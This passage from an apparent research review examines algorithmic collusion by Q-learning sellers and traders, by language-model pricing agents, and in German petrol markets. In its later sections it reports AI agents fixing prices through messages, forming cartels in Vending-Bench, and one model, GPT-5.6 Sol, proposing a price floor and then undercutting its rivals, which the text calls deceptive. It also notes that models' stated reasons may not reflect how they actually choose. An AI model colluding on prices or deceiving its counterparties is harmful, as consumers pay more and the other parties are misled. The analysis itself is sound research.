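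*Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024) proves a similar result by this kind of step-by-step elimination for a market in which the cheaper seller gets every sale. The guarantee may take an extremely long time to apply, because the bound on the number of rounds contains the factor k^(3k), where k is the number of prices. With 20 prices, this factor is about 10^78. The bound is a worst case, and prices usually became competitive much sooner in Bichler and colleagues' experiments.

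The exceptions in those experiments were identical copies of Q-learning or UCB. With UCB, prices were much closer to competitive when there were more than three sellers. Bandit algorithms with ε-greedy exploration reached competitive prices, so ε-greedy exploration alone does not produce high prices. This fits Banchio and Mantegazza's theory that high prices arise because a seller's estimates for some prices change much more slowly than its estimates for others.

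In Arunachaleswaran and colleagues' main result, which Quanta Magazine reported, one seller uses a no-regret learning algorithm and the other draws its prices from fixed probabilities. In the long run, a no-regret algorithm earns on average at least as much as the best single price would have earned in hindsight.

Suppose there are no costs, the customer always buys from the cheaper seller, and the non-reacting seller picks any price between 0 and 1 with equal probability. If the learner charges x, it makes the sale with probability 1 − x and earns x(1 − x) on average. This is highest at x = 1/2, so the learner ends up charging about 1/2 and earning 1/4 per round. The other seller makes the sale half the time at an average price of 1/4, so it earns 1/8. The customer pays 3/8 on average, while the competitive price is close to zero.

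The non-reacting seller can do better by choosing high prices more often. In the paper's numerical calculations, the best pricing probabilities for the non-reacting seller earn each seller about 0.37 per round, so the customer pays about 0.74, compared with a monopoly price of 1. The general proof gives a lower bound of less than 0.01 on the non-reacting seller's profit. If the learner's algorithm also meets a stricter no-regret condition, neither seller can gain noticeably by switching to any other algorithm.

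This outcome is hard to call either incomplete learning or collusion in Harrington's sense, because both sellers are doing as well as they can against each other and neither carries out threats. But if the other seller settled on a steady price of 0.6, the learner would discover that it could take every sale by charging slightly less, so the other seller has a reason to keep randomising. Such undercutting is ordinary competition, but the prospect of it helps to support a high average price.

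### The case for genuine collusion

The best evidence for collusion is still Calvano and colleagues' original experiment, in which forced price cuts were rarely profitable and sellers without memory earned much less. Sellers' failure to learn undercutting would not by itself explain either result.

There is now some theoretical support as well. *Learning to Charge More* describes a proof by Bertrand and others (2025) for Q-learners that remember one round of a prisoner's dilemma, which has the same structure as the two-price market. Under certain conditions, including optimistic starting estimates, they learn a strategy called win-stay, lose-shift, in which players cooperate if both made the same choice in the previous round and defect if their choices differed. If one player defects, both defect in the next round and then return to cooperation, so a defection is punished for one round. However,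 the proof assumes that both players share a single Q-table, which makes coordination easier than it would be for competing firms.

The evidence from simulations is less consistent. In Calvano and colleagues' simulations, undercutting was profitable more often than not for sellers with a two-round memory. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso attribute the high prices to agents that never try deviating. Genuine punishment and incomplete learning probably both occur, in proportions that depend on the market and the algorithm.

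Bichler and colleagues quote Abada and others (2024), who argue that the high price itself harms consumers, whatever strategy or learning process produced it. In the two-price market, customers pay 2 whether the sellers would punish a price cut or have never learned that a cut would be profitable. The explanation still matters for predicting what would bring prices down. Better information about undercutting should help if sellers haven't learned that it is profitable, but if they expect retaliation, the same information may confirm that undercutting is a bad idea.

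### Whether more capable learners compete harder

If high prices come from incomplete learning, better algorithms should lower them. Asker and colleagues' results for synchronous sellers support this prediction, as do Bichler and colleagues' 2026 results for mean-based algorithms. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso's 2026 work also supports it, because sellers that tried profitable deviations would presumably learn to use them.

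Synchronous learning also has a drawback. When a synchronous seller calculates what a lower price would have earned, it holds the rival's price fixed, so it correctly measures the immediate gain from undercutting but leaves out any price war that might follow. This makes it a better learner when rivals never retaliate, but when they do, it may compete hard because it doesn't anticipate the retaliation.

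Other work suggests that some improvements make collusion easier. *Learning to Charge More* cites Possnig (2023), who studied firms that choose quantities using actor-critic algorithms, the family that includes Frick's method. When the firms could base their decisions on more information than the previous period's price, they reached a collusive equilibrium with positive probability. Bertrand and colleagues' 2025 proof also concerns learners that can respond to the previous round.

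Frick's 2026 experiment is the most direct test in this report of a more advanced learner in a pricing market. His neural-network sellers reached high prices much faster than basic Q-learners, so greater learning ability did not restore competition. The high prices were not clearly genuine collusion, because forcing a seller to cut its price usually increased that seller's profit slightly.

More capable learners do not always compete harder. They are most likely to do so when they ignore the future or cannot respond to past prices, because a better estimate of the immediate gain from undercutting gives them a reason to cut prices. If they are patient and remember what their rivals did, more capable learners could discover either that a price cut is profitable or that it would start a price war.

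## Simulated securities markets with several learning traders

Traders with private information collude by trading less, rather than by raising prices as sellers do. Suppose two hedge funds both learn that a security is worth more than its price. Every share that either fund buys pushes the price towards the true value and makes the next share less profitable for both. Each fund considers the effect on its own profit but not on the other's, so together they buy more than would be best for the pair. If both bought less, they would earn more, but the price would stay further from the true value and be less informative to anyone who relied on it.

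In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) tested whether Q-learning traders would learn to restrain their trading. Their simulated market extends Albert Kyle's standard 1985 model of trading on private information.

### Four kinds of trader

In each round, a new security trades and then expires, much like an option on its last day. Its final value v varies around an average of 1, with a standard deviation of about 1. The market has four kinds of participant:

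- Informed speculators know v before they trade. The baseline has two of them, and they are the Q-learners.
- Noise traders buy or sell random amounts for unrelated reasons, such as a need for cash. The standard deviation of their orders is σ.
- Information-insensitive investors sell when the price is above 1 and buy when it is below, whatever the news. They could be retail investors who follow chart patterns, or pension funds hedging a short-term risk. Their demand changes by ξ shares for each unit of price.
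- The market maker sees the combined orders of speculators and noise traders, but not who sent them. It sets a price that keeps its own inventory small and, with less weight, keeps the price close to the true value.

In the baseline, ξ is 500, and the price is then almost exactly 1 + 0.002 × (total orders). The following table applies this rule to a round in which v is 2 and noise traders happen to do nothing:

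| Speculators' behaviour | Shares each buys | Price | Profit of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| They compete | 167 | 1.67 | 55.6 |
| They act as a cartel | 125 | 1.50 | 62.5 |
| One deviates from the cartel | 187.5 and 125 | 1.625 | 70.3 and 46.9 |

The information-insensitive investors take the other side of the trade, selling shares that turn out to be worth 2 each. If the speculators compete, these investors sell 333 shares at 1.67 and lose 111. If the speculators collude, they sell 250 shares at 1.50 and lose 125.

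Dou and colleagues measure collusion by the profit gain, as in the pricing studies. They call an outcome collusive if the traders earn more than the competitive profit and each could earn more in the current round by deviating, at the others' expense. This definition does not require punishment. With two speculators, the cartel profit is only 12.5% above the competitive profit, so even a profit gain of 1 would raise profits only modestly. With nine, the cartel profit would be nearly three times the competitive profit.

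### What the learners see and choose

Each speculator observes the current value of v and the previous round's v and price, but never sees another speculator's orders. It chooses among 15 quantities, ranging from slightly below the cartel amount to slightly above the competitive amount. With 31 price levels and ten possible values of v, its Q-table has 46,500 entries. The learning rate is 0.01 and the discount factor is 0.95.

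Dou and colleagues ran 1,000 sessions for each setting and stopped a session only when no speculator's preferred action had changed for a million rounds. Each session took between about 20 million and 50 billion rounds.

The speculators choose from a short list of quantities that covers little more than the range between the cartel and competitive levels, which inflates the profit gain. Under the paper's price rule, two speculators that always picked from the list at random would have a profit gain of about 0.68. A high profit gain is therefore not enough to show that the speculators learned anything, and the further tests matter more.

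### Price triggers in a quiet market

A trader using a price-trigger strategy keeps its orders small until the price moves more than expected, then trades competitively for a while. The strategy resembles the reward-punishment strategies in the pricing studies, except that the trader has to infer cheating from the price.

In the example above, two speculators acting as a cartel expect a price of 1.50. If one of them overtrades, the price rises to 1.625. At σ = 0.1, noise traders typically move the price by only 0.0002, so the other speculator can easily detect the deviation. At σ = 100, they typically move it by 0.2, more than the 0.125 caused by overtrading, so a speculator who sees a price of 1.625 can infer almost nothing about what the other did. Dou and colleagues prove that rational speculators cannot sustain price-trigger collusion if noise trading is too heavy.

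At σ = 0.1, the learning speculators had a profit gain of about 0.75. Each earned about 54 per round, roughly 10% more than under competition. Yang (2025), who discussed the paper at a finance workshop, framed its central question as whether the algorithms' final strategies match what economic theory predicts, and in this quiet market they come close.

When Dou and colleagues forced one trained speculator to trade more aggressively for a round, it earned more and its rival earned less. In the next round, both traded aggressively and earned less than usual. A surprise noise order that moved the price had a similar effect, even though neither speculator had deviated. Shocks of 2.5%, 11.5% and 15% of a speculator's usual order all led to about the same amount of extra trading, as they would under a trigger strategy. The response continued more weakly for a second round.

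A shock of 0.25% had no effect on average. Dou and colleagues interpret this as the tolerance built into a trigger strategy, but it may be due to rounding. The learners' price grid has only 31 levels, and by the paper's description of the grid, a 0.25% shock is about a tenth of the gap between two levels.

In the most convincing test, the speculators could no longer observe the previous price, and their profit gain fell to zero. They still chose from the same short list of quantities, so that list cannot explain the profit gain of 0.75. Profits in the quiet market also rose with the discount factor, as they should if the prospect of later losses restrains the speculators. Dou and colleagues acknowledge that the learned strategies do not fully meet the theoretical standard for an equilibrium, but they found no small deviation that increased profits.

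In their account, the speculators begin by trading aggressively because large orders do best while everyone explores. Once they all trade this way, profits are poor and the Q-table entries for large orders fall. At some point, small orders look better in the states that follow a moderate price move. When both speculators choose small orders there, profits are higher and the next price move is also moderate, so the same kind of state recurs. After a large price move, aggressive trading still looks best, so the "punishment" is left over from the competitive phase and not planned to deter anyone.

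### A shared learning bias in a noisy market

At σ = 100, the speculators still earned about 54 each. But when Dou and colleagues forced one of them to trade more aggressively, it earned more in that round and its rival did not react. The speculators refrained from trading more even though nothing deterred them.

This happens because noise hides the benefit of trading more. Suppose v is 2 and both speculators buy 146 shares, midway between the cartel and competitive amounts. Switching to the largest quantity on the list would earn a speculator about 2 more per round, but noise orders typically move its profit by about 29. At a learning rate of 0.01, this noise alone keeps a Q-table entry fluctuating by about 2, however long the speculator trains.

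Speculators correct overestimates of an order's value more readily than underestimates. If bad luck makes a large order look poor, the speculator stops choosing it, so its estimated value stays too low. If good luck makes it look excellent, the speculator chooses it again and later rounds correct the estimate. Noise affects large orders more, so the speculators abandon them more often. They behave as if they disliked risk, although nobody programmed them to, and all profit from one another's caution. Dou and colleagues call this mechanism "artificial stupidity" and the price triggers "artificial intelligence".

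Two results support the explanation. Profits in noisy markets rose as noise increased, the opposite of the pattern in quiet markets, and the discount factor made little difference.

The size of the bias is less clear. If noise only prevented the speculators from ranking the quantities, each would settle on an arbitrary one from the list and earn about 53 per round. At σ = 100 they earned 54, compared with 49 under competition and 55 for a cartel, so most of their profit above the competitive level could come from the range of the list. At σ = 250 they earned 54.5, which is harder to explain without a real drift towards small orders.

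Price triggers dominated when σ was below about 3, and the learning bias dominated when σ was above about 20. Between those values, both kinds of session occurred and the profit gain was lowest. The two speculators together typically trade more than 200 shares per round, so price triggers dominated only where noise trading was around 1% of informed trading or less. Few real markets are likely to have so little noise trading.

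Dou and colleagues also prove that price triggers fail when there are too few information-insensitive investors. The market maker then cares mainly about the true value and reads the order flow closely, so speculators must keep their orders small enough to hide among the noise. This makes the price too noisy to reveal cheating, even when there is little noise trading. In simulations with ξ = 5, the speculators did not punish deviations but still earned more than under competition.

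Those simulations probably test something else. At the paper's settings, the market maker's pricing formula gives its estimate of the true value a weight of only 0.4% when ξ is 5. But each order moves the price a hundred times as much as before, so the speculators trade a hundredth of their former amounts, and the same noise is a hundred times larger relative to their trades. Noise alone may again explain the absence of price triggers.

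### What collusion costs other traders

The paper charts the effects on market quality as ratios. The table below gives the same measures for the quiet baseline market, calculated from the paper's formulas by assuming that both speculators trade the amount that gives a profit gain of 0.75.

| Measure | Competition | Profit gain of 0.75 | Cartel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the news that reaches the price | 67% | 58% | 50% |
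| Price informativeness (competition = 100) | 100 | 77 | 56 |
| Mispricing (competition = 100) | 100 | 125 | 150 |
| Liquidity (competition = 100) | 100 | 70 | 50 |

Informativeness is the variance of the speculators' orders divided by the variance of the noise orders. Mispricing is the average distance between price and true value. Prices become noticeably less accurate.

The fall in liquidity has little practical effect. Liquidity is measured here as the size of the random order needed to change the market maker's inventory by one share. The information-insensitive investors absorb nearly all orders in this market, so a trader who buys 100 shares moves the price by 0.2 whether or not the speculators collude.

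At σ = 0.1, the information-insensitive investors lose about 108 per round to the two speculators. They would lose about 98 of that even if the speculators competed, because the speculators know the value and these investors do not. At σ = 100, they lose 88 and the noise traders lose 20. The noise traders' loss comes from their own effect on the price (0.002 × 100²), so they would lose the same amount if the speculators competed. In both markets, the information-insensitive investors bear the cost of collusion.

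### Whether this is collusion, and whether it would happen

The financial writer Aaron Brown objects that collusion requires an agreement. Dou and colleagues define collusion by behaviour instead of intent, and Goldstein told Knowledge at Wharton, his business school's online magazine, that they were looking for "implicit collusion that occurs between machines". As with pricing algorithms, the disagreement is partly about how to define collusion. Brown's objection is stronger in the noisy market, where the speculators do not respond to each other at all. Dou and colleagues concede that this mechanism may not count as collusion in Calvano and colleagues' sense, but they argue that it deserves equal attention because its effects on the market are much the same.

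A more practical doubt is that the speculators all run the same algorithm with the same settings. In a March 2025 draft, Dou and colleagues say this sameness helps collusion but isn't necessary for it, and they expect real trading systems to resemble one another because firms build them on similar underlying models. They also argue that no speculator would switch to a better algorithm, since the others would follow and everyone's profits would shrink. This second argument assumes much of what it needs to show, because a firm that upgrades first earns more until the others catch up, and that same temptation makes collusion hard to sustain.

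The training time is also unrealistic, since 20 million rounds at one per second would take more than three years of trading days. Dou and colleagues reply that hedge funds often train such algorithms in simulated markets before using them. In *AI Trading in Financial Markets*, a paper for a European Central Bank forum, Goldstein (2026) adds that experiments with algorithms should carry over to real markets better than experiments with people, because an algorithm is not aware of being in a laboratory. But a real market can differ from the simulated one even if the algorithm behaves the same way, and Calvano and colleagues' trained sellers did badly at first with new partners.

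### Market makers that learn

Market makers face a problem closer to that of ordinary sellers, because the spread is the price they charge. Competition leads each to narrow its spread to attract orders, so everyone who trades pays more if market makers collude to keep spreads wide.

In *Algorithmic Pricing and Liquidity in Securities Markets* (Colliard, Foucault and Lovo, 2025), Q-learning market makers quote prices to clients who may know more than they do. The market makers learned to protect themselves against informed clients, but they also charged a mark-up over the competitive price. The mark-up shrank when more market makers competed. Dou and colleagues point out that these market makers do not observe past prices. The market makers therefore cannot punish a rival for narrowing its spread, so the mark-up must have another cause, perhaps one like the learning bias.

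In *Algorithmic Collusion in Electronic Markets* (2022), Cartea, Chang and Penalva conclude that a large tick size, or minimum price step, obstructs competition between learning algorithms. A smaller tick lowers costs for other traders but slows the learning. These algorithms do not need to mislead anyone to profit, unlike the two market makers that adapted to each other's spoofing.

### Traders that inflate a bubble together

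*Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* (Dou, 2026), a newer paper by the same three economists, combines collusion with the exploitation of other traders' reactions. Its market includes positive-feedback investors, who buy after prices rise and sell after they fall, and arbitrageurs, who trade against mispricing but have limited means to do so.

Suppose good news raises the value of a share from $100 to $102. Competing speculators stop buying at around $102. In the new model, they can keep buying past that point. The rising price leads the feedback investors to buy too, which pushes it to perhaps $105. The speculators then sell to them while the price falls back to $102. The same scheme works in reverse after bad news.

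This scheme is harder to coordinate than small orders. When the price reaches $105, each speculator wants to sell before the others do, so a plan that suited everyone at the start no longer does. If someone spoils the scheme before a large bubble has formed, the others can do little to punish that trader.

The algorithms in this study have an explicit planning component that predicts how today's trades will change tomorrow's market. According to Dou, when feedback trading was strong, they learned to create and exploit bubbles without communicating, using a more elaborate price trigger. Goldstein contrasts them with the basic Q-learners of the earlier paper, which behaved differently in this market. The more capable learners did more harm here because they made prices more volatile as well as less informative.

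Knowledge at Wharton's *How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility* (October 2026) describes the scheme as coordinated manipulation of the feedback investors. The speculators' orders are real and the feedback investors respond to the price itself, so the scheme does not require spoofing. In that respect it is closer to the strategy that Mizuta's genetic algorithm found for a single trader.

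The result depends on investors who keep buying as prices rise, no matter how often they lose money. The spoofing simulations share this weakness. Real investors also chase rising prices, but they can run out of money, change their strategy or sell earlier. If many of them did, the speculators would be left holding shares they had bought for more than they were worth.

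## Experiments with language models that set prices or trade

A Q-learning seller may need over a million rounds of training in the market, but a large language model is trained before it sets its first price. Its developer trains it to predict text from an enormous collection and then to give answers that people rate highly, so it can already explain what a price war is. The model itself does not change during these experiments. In each round, a program sends it the instructions and a record of recent prices and profits, and the model replies with a price. It adapts only because the record changes, along with any notes that the program lets it save for later rounds.

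The objection that training would take decades therefore does not apply to language models. But their instructions are ordinary sentences, and small changes in wording can affect the price in ways the writer did not expect.

### Two GPT-4 sellers and their instructions

In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer put two copies of OpenAI's GPT-4 into Calvano and colleagues' market. They ran the main experiment in December 2023 and January 2024. Before that, they tested five models as monopolists, and only GPT-4 reliably found the most profitable price. This test matters because a seller that cannot price well on its own may overcharge by mistake rather than by colluding.

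Each run lasted 300 rounds. Each seller saw its cost, a price ceiling, prices and its own sales from the last 100 rounds, and the plans and insights it had written in the previous round. The sellers could not communicate with each other, and they were not told the demand formula or that their rival was a computer.

Two versions of the instructions, P1 and P2, made long-run profit the top priority. P1 also told the seller to explore different strategies but avoid actions that undermine profitability. P2 encouraged riskier exploration and included the statement that pricing below a competitor usually increases sales volume.

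Both versions produced prices above the competitive price of 1.47 over 21 runs each. P1 sellers charged more than P2 sellers, sometimes above the monopoly price of 1.92, and earned close to the monopoly profit. P2 sellers charged 1.69 on average, and their reported profits imply a profit gain of about 0.55. Sellers that set one price an hour would complete 300 rounds in less than two weeks.

The reminder in P2 gave the sellers no new information. When Fish and colleagues asked P1 sellers whether pricing below the competitor usually sells more, they answered yes all 20 times. The reminder seems to have changed what the model focused on.

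In a third version, the sellers were told that earlier profit is always preferable to later profit. Impatience should make collusion harder, but the average price stayed at about 1.69. This is weaker evidence against the theory than it looks, because a seller with a discount factor of 0.95 also prefers earlier profit, and collusion is easy to sustain at that value.

Wording also affected bidding in auctions. Two bidders valued an item equally, and the higher bidder won and paid its own bid, so competition should have pushed both bids up to the full value. Bidders accurately reminded that lower bids mean lower payments made an average profit of 11.5% of the item's value, while those reminded, also accurately, that higher bids win more often made 0.6%.

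An outright ban on collusion may have less effect than these hints. *Institutional AI* (2026) tested language models that choose quantities of two products. According to Lee, whose own experiment is described below, a ban in the prompt did not reduce collusion, but outside enforcement did.

In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated the P1 experiment with GPT-5.2, a model released two years after the original runs, at a high reasoning setting. The average price was 1.79. Average profit was a little under halfway from the competitive level to the monopoly level, and median profit was somewhat over halfway. Profits therefore stayed above the competitive level, although they were lower than GPT-4's with the same instructions.

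### Whether concern about price wars keeps prices high

Of the 88,419 sentences in the sellers' plans, 239 mentioned a price war. Nearly all of these expressed a wish to avoid one, and about 60% came from P1 sellers, who charged more. That is only a correlation, so Fish and colleagues tested whether the text affected the price.

The researchers rewound the runs to points between rounds 2 and 13, replaced one seller's plan with a sentence about avoiding a price war, erased its insights, and asked it for a price again. Over 3,024 trials, the price averaged 0.039 higher than in the original run. In a second experiment, plans to undercut the competitor lowered the price by 0.038. The insights were erased in both experiments, so the content of the plan must have made a difference for the price to rise in one and fall in the other.

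This is good evidence that a written plan influences the next price. It is weaker evidence about why prices were still high after 250 rounds, because the trials covered only the opening rounds. The effect is also small compared with the 0.22 by which P2 sellers' prices exceeded the competitive level.

Fish and colleagues also looked for retaliation in the later rounds. When a rival's price was 0.10 lower, a P1 seller's next price was about 0.01 lower on average, and a P2 seller's was about 0.002 lower. Fish and colleagues describe this as consistent with a reward-punishment strategy. Calvano and colleagues' Q-learners reacted far more strongly, responding to a forced price cut with a larger cut of their own.

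Taken literally, the P1 estimates imply a punishment too weak to deter undercutting. Suppose both sellers charge 1.80 and one permanently cuts its price to 1.62. The other would eventually lower its price only to about 1.76, and the undercutter would earn 0.348 per round instead of 0.327. But the estimates average over ordinary price movements, so they may understate the response to a large, deliberate cut. Forcing one seller to undercut, as Calvano and colleagues did, would test this directly.

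### Sellers from different companies

Competing firms may well buy pricing tools built on different models. Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, tested this situation with four sellers in the same kind of market, where the competitive price is 1.33 and the monopoly price is 2.05. The models were Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, OpenAI's GPT-5 nano and a DeepSeek Flash model, each with reasoning at its lowest setting. They received a shortened version of P1 and could not communicate.

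Lee ran 11 combinations of models 20 times each, with 200 rounds per run. The table covers the last 50 rounds for all four single-model markets and four of the seven mixed ones. A market counts as settled if prices changed in no more than five of those rounds.

| Sellers | Profit gain | Average price | Settled markets, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Claude | 0.79 | 1.91 | 19 |
| Four Gemini | 0.72 | 2.29 | 19 |
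| Four DeepSeek | 0.24 | 1.51 | 14 |
| Four GPT | −0.15 | 2.62 | 0 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 0.92 | 2.08 | 20 |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | 0.73 | 1.82 | 14 |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 0.33 | 1.56 | 16 |
| One of each | 0.02 | 1.41 | 5 |

In 14 of the GPT sellers' 20 markets, prices drifted so far above the monopoly level that many customers stopped buying. Their negative score is therefore not evidence that they competed hard, although profit alone would make these markets look competitive.

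Mixing models did not reliably lower prices. The average profit gain was 0.31 in mixed markets and 0.40 in single-model ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The market with one seller of each kind had a much lower profit gain than the single-model average, but whether that difference is still significant after correcting for multiple comparisons depends on the statistical test.

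Lee traces the pattern to opening prices. In all 220 cases for each model, Gemini sellers opened at 3.00 and Claude sellers at 2.50. Prices fell for about 30 rounds and then, in markets without GPT, mostly stopped moving, so markets that started higher tended to stay higher. The explanation is plausible, but Lee arrived at it by examining the results. Making Gemini open at a lower price would test it better.

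Retaliation was rare once prices had settled. In the first 30 rounds, Gemini and Claude sellers answered about half of their rivals' undercutting, which gave those rivals some reason to expect retaliation later. After round 30, Gemini sellers that had just been undercut lowered their own price in the next round 22% of the time, and Claude sellers did so 18% of the time. In markets shared by Gemini and DeepSeek, the DeepSeek sellers charged six cents less on average and earned more. The sellers' behavior looks closer to the "naive collusion" of locked-in Q-learners than to collusion as Harrington defines it.

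In some Gemini markets, prices stayed at 3.00 throughout. Each seller earned about 0.034 per round, less than half the competitive profit. A seller that cut its price to 2.05 would have earned about 0.46 while the others stayed at 3.00, and 0.20 even if the others had all matched the cut at once. No threat of a price war could justify staying at 3.00, so these sellers had failed to find a better price.

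Lee used one prompt and the cheapest model from each company, and did not first check whether each model could set prices well alone. The ranking may not apply to larger models. Still, the models differed so widely that it is risky to generalise from GPT-4 to language models as a whole.

### Sellers that can talk to each other

Agents that reach an agreement by exchanging messages form an ordinary cartel, even if they are software. Only experiments without messages can show tacit collusion, but several of the best-known results from 2026 come from experiments that allowed messages.

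Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a pricing game in which three to eight agents paid the same wholesale price. When the agents could talk on a private channel, they explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without one, they matched each other's prices to the penny on a public listings board, which Anthropic also calls collusion.

Only the second result is relevant here, but Anthropic does not give the prices. Sellers with identical costs can also reach identical prices by competing, so identical prices alone do not show collusion. Anthropic's explanation is that copies of similar models tend to make the same choices. If so, the effect might be weaker among different models.

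Press coverage such as Knudsen's *Testet KI-agenters «samarbeidsevner»* (2026) put price cooperation and sabotage in the same headline. The sabotage came from a separate programming experiment, unrelated to prices, in which three agents had instructions to rewrite the same software in three different languages.

In Vending-Bench, a test created by Andon Labs, a language model runs a simulated vending-machine business for a year. The Arena version places several of these businesses at one location and lets the models running them email each other. Futurism reported in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 had formed a price-fixing cartel in the Arena. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Claude Fable 5 was the only one of three models to initiate price collusion there. In the company's other business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs.

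In July 2026, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 competed at selling drinks. According to a TechCrunch account quoted by Reece (2026), all three were buying drinks at $1.50, and Sol proposed that nobody sell below $2.15. When the others agreed, Sol cut its price to $2.14. TechFeed reported that Sol finished first with about $7,400, ahead of Opus 5 with about $7,000. Sol used the agreement to keep its rivals' prices up while undercutting them, which is closer to deception than to a stable cartel.

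The instructions may have encouraged such behaviour. Manthorpe (2026) reports in *Claude Opus 4.6* that they told the agent to do "whatever it takes to maximise your bank balance". This wording is stronger than that of P1, which warned against unprofitable actions but did not imply that every action was allowed. Running the same contest with milder instructions would show how much the wording contributed.

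### What the models write about their reasons

Unlike Q-tables, language models leave written explanations of their choices. *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* quotes Claude Opus 4.8 turning down a chance to raise prices with a competitor because it was risky and probably against the rules. The older Claude Sonnet 4.5 had cited ethics and integrity. If Opus 4.8's stated reasons are genuine, it might collude where it saw no risk of punishment. But the words alone don't establish that, because a model's stated reasoning need not reflect the computation that produced its choice. Lee cites experiments by Turpin and others (2023) on this point and treats the sellers' notes only as descriptions.

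In Lee's data, DeepSeek sellers mentioned price wars in 53% of rounds and Claude sellers in only 4%, yet markets of four Claude sellers had much higher prices. The DeepSeek sellers may have written about price wars because they were in the middle of them. They also described their final prices as tacit collusion, although half of the all-DeepSeek markets had settled near the competitive level. The Gemini sellers stuck at 3.00 wrote that no firm had an incentive to change its price, although any of them could have multiplied its profit by charging less.

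A model's stated reasons are therefore most useful as hypotheses to test, as Fish and colleagues did by changing the text and checking whether the price moved. Asking a model in advance whether it will collude is a poor substitute for such a test. When Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT, running GPT-4, whether it would lead a user to collude with other sellers, the answer was no, but a shopkeeper who relied on that answer could still end up charging the prices that GPT-4 set in the experiment.

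## Pricing algorithms and spoofing in real markets

In a simulation, researchers can read a seller's Q-table, switch off its learning or force it to cut its price. In a real market, they usually see only prices or orders and have to infer what kind of program, if any, produced them. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2022) say a key reason nobody had linked pricing software to higher prices in practice was that firms rarely reveal which software they use or when they adopted it. In their study of German petrol stations, they first had to infer which stations used the software.

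### Finding the software in petrol prices

Since August 2013, German petrol stations have had to report every price change in real time to a public body, which shares the prices with websites, apps and car navigation systems. The authorities wanted to help drivers find cheap petrol, partly because they were worried about tacit collusion. The rule also lets each station see all its rivals' prices immediately, which makes a price cut easy to punish. According to trade publications, AI pricing software became widely available to German stations in 2017.

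Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, searched these records for stations whose pricing habits suddenly changed. Two of the four authors summarise the method in an article of the same name, Clark and Ershov (2023). They looked at four signs of automation:

- how many times a day the station changes its price
- how quickly it reacts to a competitor's price change
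- how its prices respond to changes in the price of crude oil
- how its prices respond to local weather

For each station and each sign, a statistical test picks the week with the clearest difference between behaviour before and after it. A station counts as an adopter if the weeks for at least two signs fall within four weeks of each other. For example, a station would count if it went from five price changes a day to nine in early July 2017 and its usual reaction time dropped from two hours to twenty minutes later that month. It would not count if its reaction time dropped in November instead.

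About 20% of stations passed this test, and most of the breaks came in the summer of 2017. The timing suggests that the test detects stations installing pricing software, but it does not show what kind they installed, because a simple program that matches the price of the station across the road would also change prices more often and react faster.

### Margins with and without rivals

A station that chooses to buy pricing software may also have a better manager or a local market that is about to change, so simply comparing adopters with other stations could mislead. Assad and colleagues therefore used an instrument, a variable that makes adoption more likely but should not otherwise affect a station's margin. Their instrument was the share of the brand's stations that had adopted the software, which stands in for a decision at the brand's headquarters that outsiders cannot observe. If headquarters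 promotes the software across Germany, a station in Kassel becomes more likely to adopt it for reasons unrelated to its own manager or local market.

Headquarters might change its general pricing policy in the same months, and the software's estimated effect would then include the effect of that change. In a January draft, Assad and colleagues (2021) tried local broadband quality as an alternative instrument, because most of this software runs in the cloud. The estimates were similar but somewhat larger. This makes a policy change a less likely explanation, since a brand's pricing policy is unlikely to vary with local broadband speeds.

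Adopting the software raised margins (the retail price minus the wholesale price) by roughly 15%, according to Clark and Ershov. The published study found higher margins only at stations that had competitors. Better demand prediction would not easily explain this pattern, because it should also help stations without competitors. The draft found that those stations lowered their highest prices after adopting.

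In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if every station adopted a pricing algorithm. Clark and Ershov put the increase at almost 40%, compared with markets where no station had adopted one. MSI's *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2024), the announcement of a talk by Ershov, gives 30%. The draft reports that in two-station markets, average margins and prices did not change if only one station adopted. If both did, margins rose by 3.2 cents a litre and prices by 4 cents, which adds €2 to the cost of filling a 50-litre tank.

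The average effect depends on how the researchers define adoption. The draft used only three signs of adoption, counted about 30% of stations as adopters, and found that margins rose 9% on average. In two-station markets where both stations adopted, it found a 38% increase, close to Clark and Ershov's later figure.

### The year before margins rose

The case for learned collusion rests largely on what happened in the two-station markets after both stations adopted pricing algorithms. According to the draft, margins did not start to rise until about a year later. Around the same time, stations became more likely to respond immediately to a rival's price cut with their own, but no more likely to follow a price increase. The station with the higher price also became less likely to undercut the other. Assad and colleagues conclude that the algorithms learned that undercutting would not be profitable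 because the rival would always follow.

A year is a plausible time for people or software to learn this, but it is very short for the kind of learning in the simulations. Even at twenty price changes a day, a year contains only 7,300 rounds. Calvano and colleagues' simulated sellers needed about 200 times as many rounds, and Frick's faster ones about seven times as many. Software vendors say that their programs first train on historical data, which could shorten the process. Managers may also have spent the year adjusting the settings, a vendor may have updated its product, or station owners may have noticed that cutting prices no longer won them customers.

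Matching a price cut does not require learning either, because a programmer can write that rule in one line. Clark and Ershov call the behaviour "somewhat analogous" to punishment strategies and say they know of no direct evidence of anticompetitive conduct by the companies. They also do not know whether neighbouring stations used the same vendor's software, and suggest that competition authorities carry out a census to find out.

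Sweden is a useful comparison because researchers there knew which station used which algorithm, and when. Friberg first analysed the Swedish market in *Algoritmisk prissättning på drivmedelsmarknader* (2024), a report using data collected for a government inquiry. *Pricing Algorithms* (Friberg, 2025), which covers 2021 to 2023, found only a handful of stations using AI. These stations changed their prices much more often after adopting it. Their margins were somewhat lower on average, although they charged relatively more during the afternoon peak in demand. The Swedish Competition Authority (2024) also described AI fuel pricing in Sweden as experimental.

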